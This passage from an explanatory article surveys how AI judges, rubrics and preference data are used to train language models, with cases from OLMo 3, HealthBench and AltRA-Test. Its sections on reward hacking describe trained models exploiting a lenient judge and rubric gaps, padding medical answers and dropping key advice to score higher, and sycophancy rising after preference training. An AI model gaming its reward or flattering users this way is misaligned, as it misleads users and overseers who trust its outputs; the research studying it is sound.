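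One response to these biases is to train a model specifically for judging. Lambert lists several such models, including Prometheus and Auto-J, but reports that documented training recipes rarely use them. He thinks most developers do not need their own judge, because laboratories already train leading general models extensively to judge outputs.

### What open recipes disclose

Ai2 released OLMo 3, one of the best-documented recent models, in late 2025. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a version called Think that reasons at length before it answers. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers trained Think with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected answer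 from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size.

No person or AI judge compared the two answers, because the larger model's answer always counted as the better one. The method relies on the contrast between them. When the developers used SFT alone to train OLMo 3 on more of Qwen3 32B's answers, its performance fell, but the same answers became useful when paired with worse ones.

Ai2 applied this rule to mathematics and programming, as well as to over 42,000 prompts from chat datasets and nearly 12,000 about safety. After the DPO stage, the 32-billion-parameter Think model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 69.1 to 78.6, while its safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3. A much larger model probably does usually write the better chat answer, but size is a less obvious guide to which requests a model should refuse.

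However, AlpacaEval's scores come from an AI judge, so even the improvement in chat was not measured by human raters. Longer reinforcement learning later brought the chat score back down to 69.1, while results in mathematics and instruction-following improved. Ai2 would need human raters to find out whether users would notice the drop in chat quality.

The reinforcement-learning stage also used an AI judge. About a fifth of the 104,869 prompts there were general chat, and Qwen3 32B scored the answers from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. Programs checked mathematics, code and precise instructions. This setup could introduce a form of self-preference. OLMo 3 had just learned to favour answers written by Qwen3 32B, so if Qwen3 32B gives higher scores to answers in its own style, it would have rewarded OLMo 3 for imitating that style.

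For the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which answers without long reasoning, Ai2 combined the size rule with AI judging. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs built with the size rule, 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 10,000 synthetic pairs from longer conversations. GPT-4.1 chose among answers from 23 open models, so it never judged its own answers.

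The same paper reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage in the 7-billion-parameter model. People often blame human raters for rewarding sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth, but no human chose between the answers here. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the size-rule pairs alone, so an AI judge was better than no judge in this respect.

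People still selected and filtered the data for OLMo 3, and many of the prompts came from real conversations. Before choosing a final version of the Think model, the developers also audited the candidates informally by asking each one a set of questions and reading the answers, which they call "vibe-testing".

Other published recipes show a similar range. Ai2 used AI judges to build preference pairs for Tülu 3. Lambert reports that NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models still use human preference data alongside AI feedback, and that the labelling company Scale AI helped supply the human data. Much of this data comes from the HelpSteer projects, whose raters scored general helpfulness, not just tone, humour or safety.

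Neither Ai2 nor NVIDIA has divided the work between human raters and AI judges as the strong claim would suggest. Ai2 trained OLMo 3 without human preference labels, even for chat and safety, while NVIDIA has kept paying for them on a broad mix of tasks. OLMo 3 shows that a developer can build a capable assistant without them, but Ai2 did not train a matching version with human labels, so we don't know whether they would have improved it.

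### What the large laboratories disclose

The largest laboratories publish more about the behaviour they want than about who labels the training data. Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, has updated the principles, and has experimented with principles written by groups outside the company. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It has also trained reasoning models, beginning with o1, to refer to written safety policies while working out an answer. These methods give AI feedback a clear role in safety training, but they don't rule out human labels there.

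Some preference labels now come from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that companies may use these choices to train later models or only to compare existing ones. Outsiders usually can't tell which.

Developers have not disclosed the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. One possible reason is that human labels give developers finer control over a model's personality or its behaviour in real products, but Lambert says nobody has studied whether they do.

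## Turning a judgement into checkable criteria

A program can check whether a condolence note has fewer than 60 words, but not whether it is kind. Researchers have nevertheless extended training with automatic rewards beyond mathematics and code to medicine, science and fiction. They do this with rubrics, which split a judgement into smaller questions for an AI judge to answer. Developers often write a separate rubric for each request, whereas Constitutional AI drew on one set of principles for all requests.

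According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can supply the whole reward when nobody can verify an answer. When the answer can be verified, rubrics can also reward good reasoning, which a check of the final answer ignores. On this view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the simplest case, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check.

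### From a list of criteria to a reward

Much of the later work builds on *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the labelling company Scale AI. Someone has to write the criteria first, and physicians wrote about 48,000 of them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for roughly 40,000 medical and scientific questions, so they had OpenAI's models write them. The models turned a reference answer to each question into seven or eight criteria on average, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, an essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours.

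The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then gave each criterion a mark of 1 if the answer met it and 0 if it did not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The researchers worded the pitfalls so that an answer earned credit by avoiding the mistake. If w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j is its mark, the reward is the share of the available credit that the answer earned:

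$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a holistic version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This leaves the judge to decide how the criteria combine.

The reward then goes into a reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in this study), and the algorithm makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

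### A rubric for the condolence note

Suppose a developer writes five criteria for the condolence note and gives them the same kinds of weight. Note A reads: "Dear Sam, I'm so sorry about your dad. Let me cover your meetings this week so you don't have to think about work. No need to reply." A new note, C, reads: "Dear Sam, I am sorry for the loss of your father, who was surely a remarkable man. I can take your meetings. Bereavement leave and counselling are available through HR. Please confirm by Friday which you will be using."

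| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sorrow at the death | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has fewer than 60 words | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers specific practical help | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says something good about the father | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions support available to the colleague | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.7/3.7 = 0.73 | 3.7/3.7 = 1.00 |

Note C scores highest, although almost anyone would rather receive note A. The judge marked every criterion correctly, but note C's compliment is empty because the writer plainly never met the father, and its last sentence gives a grieving man a deadline. Note A's warmth comes from how its three sentences work together, so no single criterion can capture it. The rubric also leaves out Sam's circumstances. If his father treated him badly, praise for the father would hurt him but still earn 0.7.

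Suppose the model writes notes A and C and two others that score 0.73 and 0.54. The average of the four scores is 0.75. Note C is 0.25 above it and note A is 0.02 below, so training pushes the model towards C and very slightly away from A.

The obvious fix is to add a pitfall, "Asks nothing of the colleague", with a weight of 0.9. Note A passes, and its reward becomes 3.6/4.6, or 0.78. Note C fails but still gets a higher reward, 3.7/4.6, or 0.80, because the compliment and the mention of counselling add slightly more than the deadline takes away.

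### Evidence that rubrics help

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of reward. The simplest baseline was an AI judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, much like the direct form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The holistic rubric reward produced relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

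A further experiment compared physicians' rubrics with ones written by a model, by training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
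| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped whether or not a reference answer was available. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a good answer. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers scored only 20.4%.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method, though, because it also marks answers against rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's leniency would also have scored higher on the test. Such exploitation can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has a correct option.

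Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak pitfalls because writing a useful one requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

### How models game a rubric

A model can raise its reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacking that exploits the judge's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric.

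Three stronger models re-marked the answers to find the training judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria for which all three stronger models denied credit rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a required point, or was merely on the right topic. A judge like this might accept "let me know if I can help" as specific practical help. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise during training.

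A stronger training judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. In the medical run with that judge, the three reference models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and about one each for relevance, factual correctness and overall quality.

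The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that depend on its being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than all the ways it might mislead or ramble. This evidence is correlational, and no person compared the whole answers. The reference models agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but the models could share a bias when judging an answer as a whole.

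*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores for individual criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Coverage, measured with HealthBench's detailed criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness was measured with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer stated an emergency referral clearly. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

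The incentive was visible before training began. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still score higher, as note C does with its compliment.

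Their remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. For the condolence note, one group might contain sorrow, practical help and asking nothing of the colleague, with a combined weight of 2.6. The word limit could stand alone, and the remarks about the father and available support could form a third group. Note A would score (2.6 + 1.0)/4.6, or 0.78. Note C would fail the first group and score (1.0 + 1.0)/4.6, or 0.43. The better note now scores higher, but only because somebody had noticed the deadline and written a criterion about it.

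In the medical experiment, grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, and having the judge score the whole list at once raised it to 36.7. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. Adding up the marks clearly caused part of the drop, since the criteria stayed the same, but none of these changes brought the score close to the original 54.1. Even combining everything into one all-or-nothing requirement raised it to only 36.9. The gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain some of the remaining drop.

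Subjective tasks are not necessarily easier to game. When rewards were simply added up, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two AI judges given no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers do not know why writing improved, and they did not use human raters to confirm the improvement.

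### What fits on a list

These results suggest that rubrics work best for coverage, explicit constraints and known faults. A rubric can require a medical answer to give the dose, or forbid a deadline in a condolence note. It is less useful for judging the effect of the whole answer, and it can't cover a fault that nobody foresaw. Originality is hard to turn into a criterion because a rubric's author can write "Is the story original?" but can't say in advance what an original story will contain, so whoever marks the story still has to make the judgement.

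Fiction is a good test of the limits of such criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a rubric of 13 criteria, including plot, pacing, dialogue and originality, to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for each criterion was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

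The researchers chose to train for 100 steps after trying longer runs on a single criterion. In those runs, the models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Similarly, training on a fixed rubric raised the reward steadily without consistently improving the stories, and a run of stray symbols appeared in the middle of a sentence in one story about a reporter.

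On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the full method beat the original model 73.9% of the time. A baseline based on *Rubrics as Rewards* won 57.5%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from comparing stories instead of scoring them one by one. The method still won 69.6% without the gradual introduction of criteria, but only 55.7% without the comparisons. The order of the criteria mattered little, as three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

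On HealthBench, by contrast, gradual introduction with ordinary scores improved on the original model by 13.4%, almost as much as the full method's 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues think this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but "Is the dialogue natural?" has no obvious passing mark, so it helps to compare two stories on that question. With such comparisons, the rubric replaces one preference judgement with 13 narrower ones, all made by an AI judge.

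Three professional annotators also compared the stories, each judging 500 pairs. They preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.548). This is much better evidence than an AI judge's approval, but only AI judges compared the full method with the *Rubrics as Rewards* baseline.

### Who checks the rubric?

Human work has shifted towards writing rubrics, and one could argue that people are now needed only for that. A judge can apply the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench to any number of answers, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that models can do much of the rubric writing if they have a good reference answer.

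Other comparisons are less encouraging. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports only moderate rank correlations, from 0.331 to 0.545, between scores based on model-written rubrics and scores based on human-written ones. The best method in *Rubricon* (2026) averaged 0.428 against human rubrics on four benchmarks. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write criteria for 1,147 pairs of answers, and rubrics from leading models did considerably worse than the experts' criteria. The researchers chose difficult pairs with misleading surface features, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

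Some mistakes in model-written rubrics are easy for a person to spot. A sample question in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and listed an explanation of immulcifiers as an important criterion.

Careful authors can make subtler mistakes. The five criteria for the condolence note are all sensible, and their fault appears only when someone compares notes A and C. To test a rubric, a developer can collect human preference labels on pairs of answers and count how often the rubric scores the preferred answer higher. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes using such labels earlier, to derive rubrics from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keep only those consistent with the recorded preference. If an AI judge supplied the labels, this filter would show only that the rubric agrees with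 the judge.

The results of a rubric test also depend on which answers are paired. Gunjal and colleagues tested their rubrics on about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, pairing an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered copy. Rubrics helped judge models of every size pick the approved answer. This shows that judges using rubrics can detect a known kind of damage, but not that they would rank two independently written answers as people do.

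A rubric that passes such a test before training can still fail later, because training changes the answers it is used to rank. Before training, the model may never write anything like note C. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A developer who had checked the rubric only on the original model's answers would have missed this drop.

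AI judges can help watch for this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes marking the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treating a large gap between their scores as a sign of gaming. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study when a model starts to exploit them. But two judges using the same rubric would both give note C full marks, so comparing their marks would not show that it is the worse note. A judge without the rubric might notice, but people would need to audit that judge too, on the trained model's answers.

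## Testing whether an AI judge can replace human raters

In an audit, an AI judge might choose the same condolence note as most raters 74% of the time. Deciding whether that is good enough to stop paying for human labels requires a comparable figure for people, but the obvious ways of getting one are unfair to either the judge or the human raters.

### Why matching the majority doesn't settle it

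Suppose that most people would rather receive one particular note in each pair, and that each rater picks that note 80% of the time, independently of the others. If three raters vote on each pair, their majority picks the preferred note 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. An equally accurate fourth rater will match that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of pairs. An AI judge that matches the majority on 74% of pairs is as good as a person on this task, even though the figure looks low.

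Scoring the three raters against their own majority would make the judge look worse than it is. Each rater matches the majority on 84% of pairs, but that figure is inflated because the rater's own vote helped decide the majority.

If tastes are more mixed and each rater picks the popular note only 60% of the time, the fourth rater would match the majority on 53% of pairs, and a judge that always picked the popular note would match the majority on 65%. A judge that matches the majority on 60% of pairs is therefore worse than a human rater on the first task but better than one on the second, so no single pass mark works for both.

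### The alt-test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) similarly object that researchers report accuracy or correlation with no established rule for what is sufficient. They propose the alt-test, which compares the judge with one rater at a time.

In a worked example, three raters have labelled the same 100 pairs. The researcher sets rater 1 aside and checks, for each pair, whether the judge or rater 1 agrees better with the other two. The judge does better on 20 pairs, rater 1 does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good on 85% of pairs and rater 1 on 80%. Because the judge is much cheaper, the researcher deducts an allowance from the rater's figure, which is 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. If rater 1 is a crowdworker, the reduced figure is 70%,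 and the judge's 85% is significantly higher in a t-test (p is about 0.007). If the judge had instead scored five points below rater 1, it would still have been within the allowance, but 100 pairs would have been too few to establish that.

The researcher repeats this for the other two raters, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt.

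The alt-test works only if the same raters have labelled many of the same items. Large preference datasets often don't meet that condition, and some don't record who gave which label.

### AltRA-Test and its resampled panels

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement. Their group includes all three inventors of the alt-test, and their new test needs only three or more human labels per item. It measures what happens to agreement when the judge takes one person's place:

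1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these three-person panels, and in each copied panel replace one randomly chosen label with the judge's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, across the all-human panels and again across the mixed ones.

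Suppose raters voted A, A, A, B on a pair of notes, and the program draws A, A and B. If the judge's vote is A and it replaces the B, the panel becomes unanimous. If it replaces an A, nothing changes. A vote of B from the judge either leaves the panel unchanged or turns it into A, B, B.

Let R_h be the agreement of the all-human panels and R_m that of the mixed ones. For each draw, the program calculates

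$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

The last term is the margin, the loss the researcher will tolerate for cheaper labels. The judge may increase human disagreement, measured as 1 − R_h, by up to a tenth. The program repeats the procedure (300 times in the main experiments), and the judge passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero, which means it stays within the margin in about 95% of the draws. For panels of k people, the margin is multiplied by 3/k, because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three.

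The mixed panel's agreement is a diluted measure of the judge, since two of its three members are still people. Three people form three pairs, and the judge belongs to two of them. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, a result that Omar and colleagues derive reduces to

$$R_m = \frac{R_h + 2A}{3}, \qquad A = \frac{3R_m - R_h}{2}$$

where A is the judge's agreement with a person. This makes it possible to estimate from a published R_m how closely a judge agrees with people.

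The researchers tested the procedure on simulated raters, for whom they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the raters and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. On tasks with only two possible labels, it accepted only 82% of the better judges, even with 200 items. Choosing between A and B is such a task, so preference labels may need more than the 100 items that often suffice elsewhere.

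CIFAR-10H, a set of labelled photographs, is one of the few real datasets with known answers. Omar and colleagues ran 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed the test. None of the other 36 passed.

### Persuasion and general preferences

AI judges given the default prompt, which has them reason before answering, clearly failed the test on a dataset of persuasiveness ratings. Human agreement on this dataset is 0.31, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07, and the mixed panel's agreement must stay above about 0.24. The best panel reached 0.18. By the formula above, the agreement between that panel's judge and people was only about 0.12.

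GPT-5.6 Terra did better when its prompt included worked examples, and its panel averaged 0.27. Omar and colleagues still list persuasion among the datasets on which no judge passed. An average above 0.24 is not enough if the result falls below the margin in too many draws.

The result was the opposite for general preferences. Human agreement on MultiPref is 0.28, close to the 0.27 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with a different measure. The margin is again about 0.07, so the panel must stay above about 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro's panel reached 0.33. Its estimated agreement with people is about 0.36, higher than the agreement among people.

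An AI judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, because individual raters make mistakes and have unusual tastes. A judge that always picks the option most raters prefer will agree with a typical rater more often than another typical rater would.

### Results across tasks

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, which gave 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, 71 of the combinations passed (35%). When a combination counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods worked, 95 passed (47%). This figure is somewhat generous because it gives each judge several attempts on the same items. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, 83 passed.

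The next table covers the text datasets closest to safety and humour. "Required" is the level the mixed panel must stay above, and "best panel" is the highest average any of the 11 text judges reached with any prompt.

| Judgement | Dataset | Human agreement | Required | Best panel | Judges that passed with their best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational safety | DICES-350 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 4 of 11 |
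| Irony | EPIC | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9 of 11 |
| Moral judgement | Scruples | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.45 | At least Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Severity of hate speech | Measuring-Hate-Speech | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | None |
| Severity of abuse | ConvAbuse | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 3 of 11 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the test on 16 of the 20 datasets. No judge passed on the other four, which cover persuasion, hate speech, loneliness and the quality of image captions, so Gemini must have passed on moral judgement and MultiPref.

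The judges didn't consistently pass objective tasks and fail subjective ones. Some passed both irony and moral judgement, which are standard examples of subjective tasks. People agree almost perfectly about how lonely the writer of a text is (0.90), but the best judge's panel reached only 0.69. Worked examples helped most judges on that task, so part of their difficulty may have been learning how the annotators separated one level of loneliness from the next. People agree less about restaurant star ratings (0.72), yet all 11 judges passed that task.

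The pass-or-fail results also hide how close the failures were. On hate speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro's best panel reached 0.51, which implies that it agreed with people about 94% as much as they agreed with one another. It failed because human agreement of 0.53 leaves a small margin. Where human agreement is 0.20, the margin is wide enough that a judge could pass with an agreement of only 0.08. The four judges that passed on safety did much better than that, but developers should check the size of the gap as well as whether the judge passed.

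Different tests can also give different results. Across nine datasets to which both applied, AltRA-Test and the alt-test agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On safety, AltRA-Test accepted four judges and the alt-test accepted nine. On irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine and the alt-test accepted none, possibly because each annotator labelled only some of the items, which left the alt-test with less data for each comparison. The right answers on these datasets are unknown, so the experiment cannot show which test was correct.

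### When a pass means little

If raters hardly agree, replacing one of them with a coin toss changes little. A judge that labels at random has an agreement with people of zero, so the mixed panel's agreement is R_h/3. That is within the margin whenever

$$\frac{R_h}{3} > R_h - 0.1(1 - R_h)$$

which holds for any R_h below about 0.13. The pass condition is stricter than this because the judge has to clear the margin in nearly every draw. In simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6–12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% when it was lower still.

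Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets are below that, all of them judgements of generated images, web pages, speech or video. On one set of speech-quality ratings, human agreement was 0.05 and all seven audio judges passed the test. Replacing those raters would do little harm, but only because their labels contained little shared signal. Human agreement on the safety and irony datasets is right at the recommended minimum.

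Passing the test can also be misleading when human raters agree with each other fairly well. If the raters and the judge both favour longer notes, the test counts their shared bias as agreement. The test also replaces one label in three, whereas a developer who switches to an AI judge usually replaces them all, leaving no human labels to dilute the judge's own biases.

The standard test can also favour the majority. In a simulation where a large and a small group of raters held different views, judges that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated. For DICES-350, Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Of the four judges that had passed overall, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra narrowly failed among Latinx raters but passed in every other group. Latinx raters agreed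 with one another more than any other group did (0.25), which left the smallest margin and may explain some of the failures. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that a good judge will fail in one of them by chance.

A proposed stricter version of the test, for developers who want to preserve disagreement, fails any judge that raises agreement too much. It needs more data. With 300 items, it accepted simulated judges that were exactly as accurate as the raters only 52% of the time.

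### Agreement among judges

Developers can avoid human labels by checking whether several AI judges agree, but the judges might share a mistake. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how often agreement among judges can be trusted. Their main evidence comes from 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer on three rubrics. The task quality rubric covered requirements that a rater could verify. The researchers classed the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective.

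| Average correlation between | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| A judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Judge–person as a share of person–person | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On linguistic acceptability, the first two rows show that the judges agreed with one another as well as people did. The third row shows that the judges used a standard at least partly different from people's, so their agreement with one another is not enough to show that they were as reliable as human raters.

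The study's name comes from a geometric way of describing this. One can subtract the average from each judge's scores and treat the results as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two judges' arrows is the correlation between their scores. The angle is 0° when the judges rank the answers identically and one's scores are an evenly stretched version of the other's, and 90° when their scores are uncorrelated.

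The choice of comparison matters here as much as it did for majority votes. When the researchers correlated a judge's task-quality ratings with the average of all three raters rather than with a single rater, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, higher than the 0.474 between two people. It rose because an average of three raters is less noisy and therefore easier to match, not because the judge had improved. For a fair comparison, the researchers set one person aside and compared both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On task quality, the angle was 60.7° for the judges and 56.4° for the person. On linguistic acceptability, the angles were 75.4° and 64.4°.

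Averaging several AI judges reduces their random errors but not any bias they share. On task quality, the average of just two judges was closer to the other raters than a single person was. On the other two rubrics, the average of all five was less close than a single person, and the researchers project that no number of similar judges would match one.

That projection makes the judges look worse than the underlying figures do. When the angles are converted back to correlations, averaging five judges raises their agreement from 58% to 88% of a single person's on linguistic acceptability, and from 66% to 94% on hallucinations. Most of the shortfall was noise that averaging could remove. The judges shared the rest, so adding more judges of the same kind would not fix it.

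The study's other dataset contains comparisons between two answers giving medical advice in three Indian languages. The kappa between AI judges was 0.445, but between judges and people it was only 0.128. It is unclear whether the judges did badly, because the dataset merges 15 annotators' labels into a single set and so doesn't show how well people agreed with one another. If the kappa between people was also near 0.13, the judges agreed with people about as well as another person would.

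### Are hallucinations a matter of taste?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim, such as an invented dose in medical advice. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evidence can settle a factual claim. On that view, the hallucinations rubric should be grouped with the checkable rubric, however much raters disagree.

Human raters probably disagree about hallucinations because claims are tedious to verify and some raters know more than others. A low correlation between an AI judge and a human rater may therefore mean that either the judge or the rater missed errors. More preference labels wouldn't show which, so a developer would need someone to look up the facts.

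Classifying hallucinations as objective rather than subjective weakens the study's contrast between the two kinds of rubric. The judges would succeed on one objective rubric and fail on the other, and linguistic acceptability would be the only subjective rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels and ambiguous items could also explain the contrast. The finding that judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people does not depend on how the rubrics are classified.

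### Noticing a quality and valuing it

An AI judge might disagree with people because it fails to detect that a note is cold, or because it detects the coldness but gives more weight to good grammar. Mukherjee and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations. Cao and colleagues tried to separate them, using 21 AI judges and 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. Each judge chose the better answer in a pair and also compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy and level of detail.

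When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over the winner. All 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other plan more insightful. The judges apparently detected the same differences between the plans but weighted them differently. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 23 selected cases, agreeing 92.3% of the time on attributes and 62.1% on winners, but the sample is too small to be more than suggestive.

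The average leaves out some difficult cases, because the researchers counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. It also includes attributes that matter little to the final choice. Agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness, but only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. This gap is another reason not to assume that factual judgements are easier to automate.

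If a judge's errors come mainly from how much weight it gives each attribute, a small number of labels may correct them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and used existing preference or benchmark labels to learn how much each attribute should count. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels from each source, this method worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges used to compare the two. However, some of the labels came from AI, and it is unclear whether a judge that still disagrees with 28% of them is as good as another human rater.

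### Have good judges already reached the human ceiling?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that people are too inconsistent to serve as the standard for judging emotional support. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45 and note that human ratings vary with the rater's identity and culture and favour longer responses. Their five AI judges correlated at 0.47–0.63 individually and about 0.84 as an ensemble, which they describe as at or above the human ceiling. They also checked that the judges' rankings held across model families and matched the known order of older and newer models.

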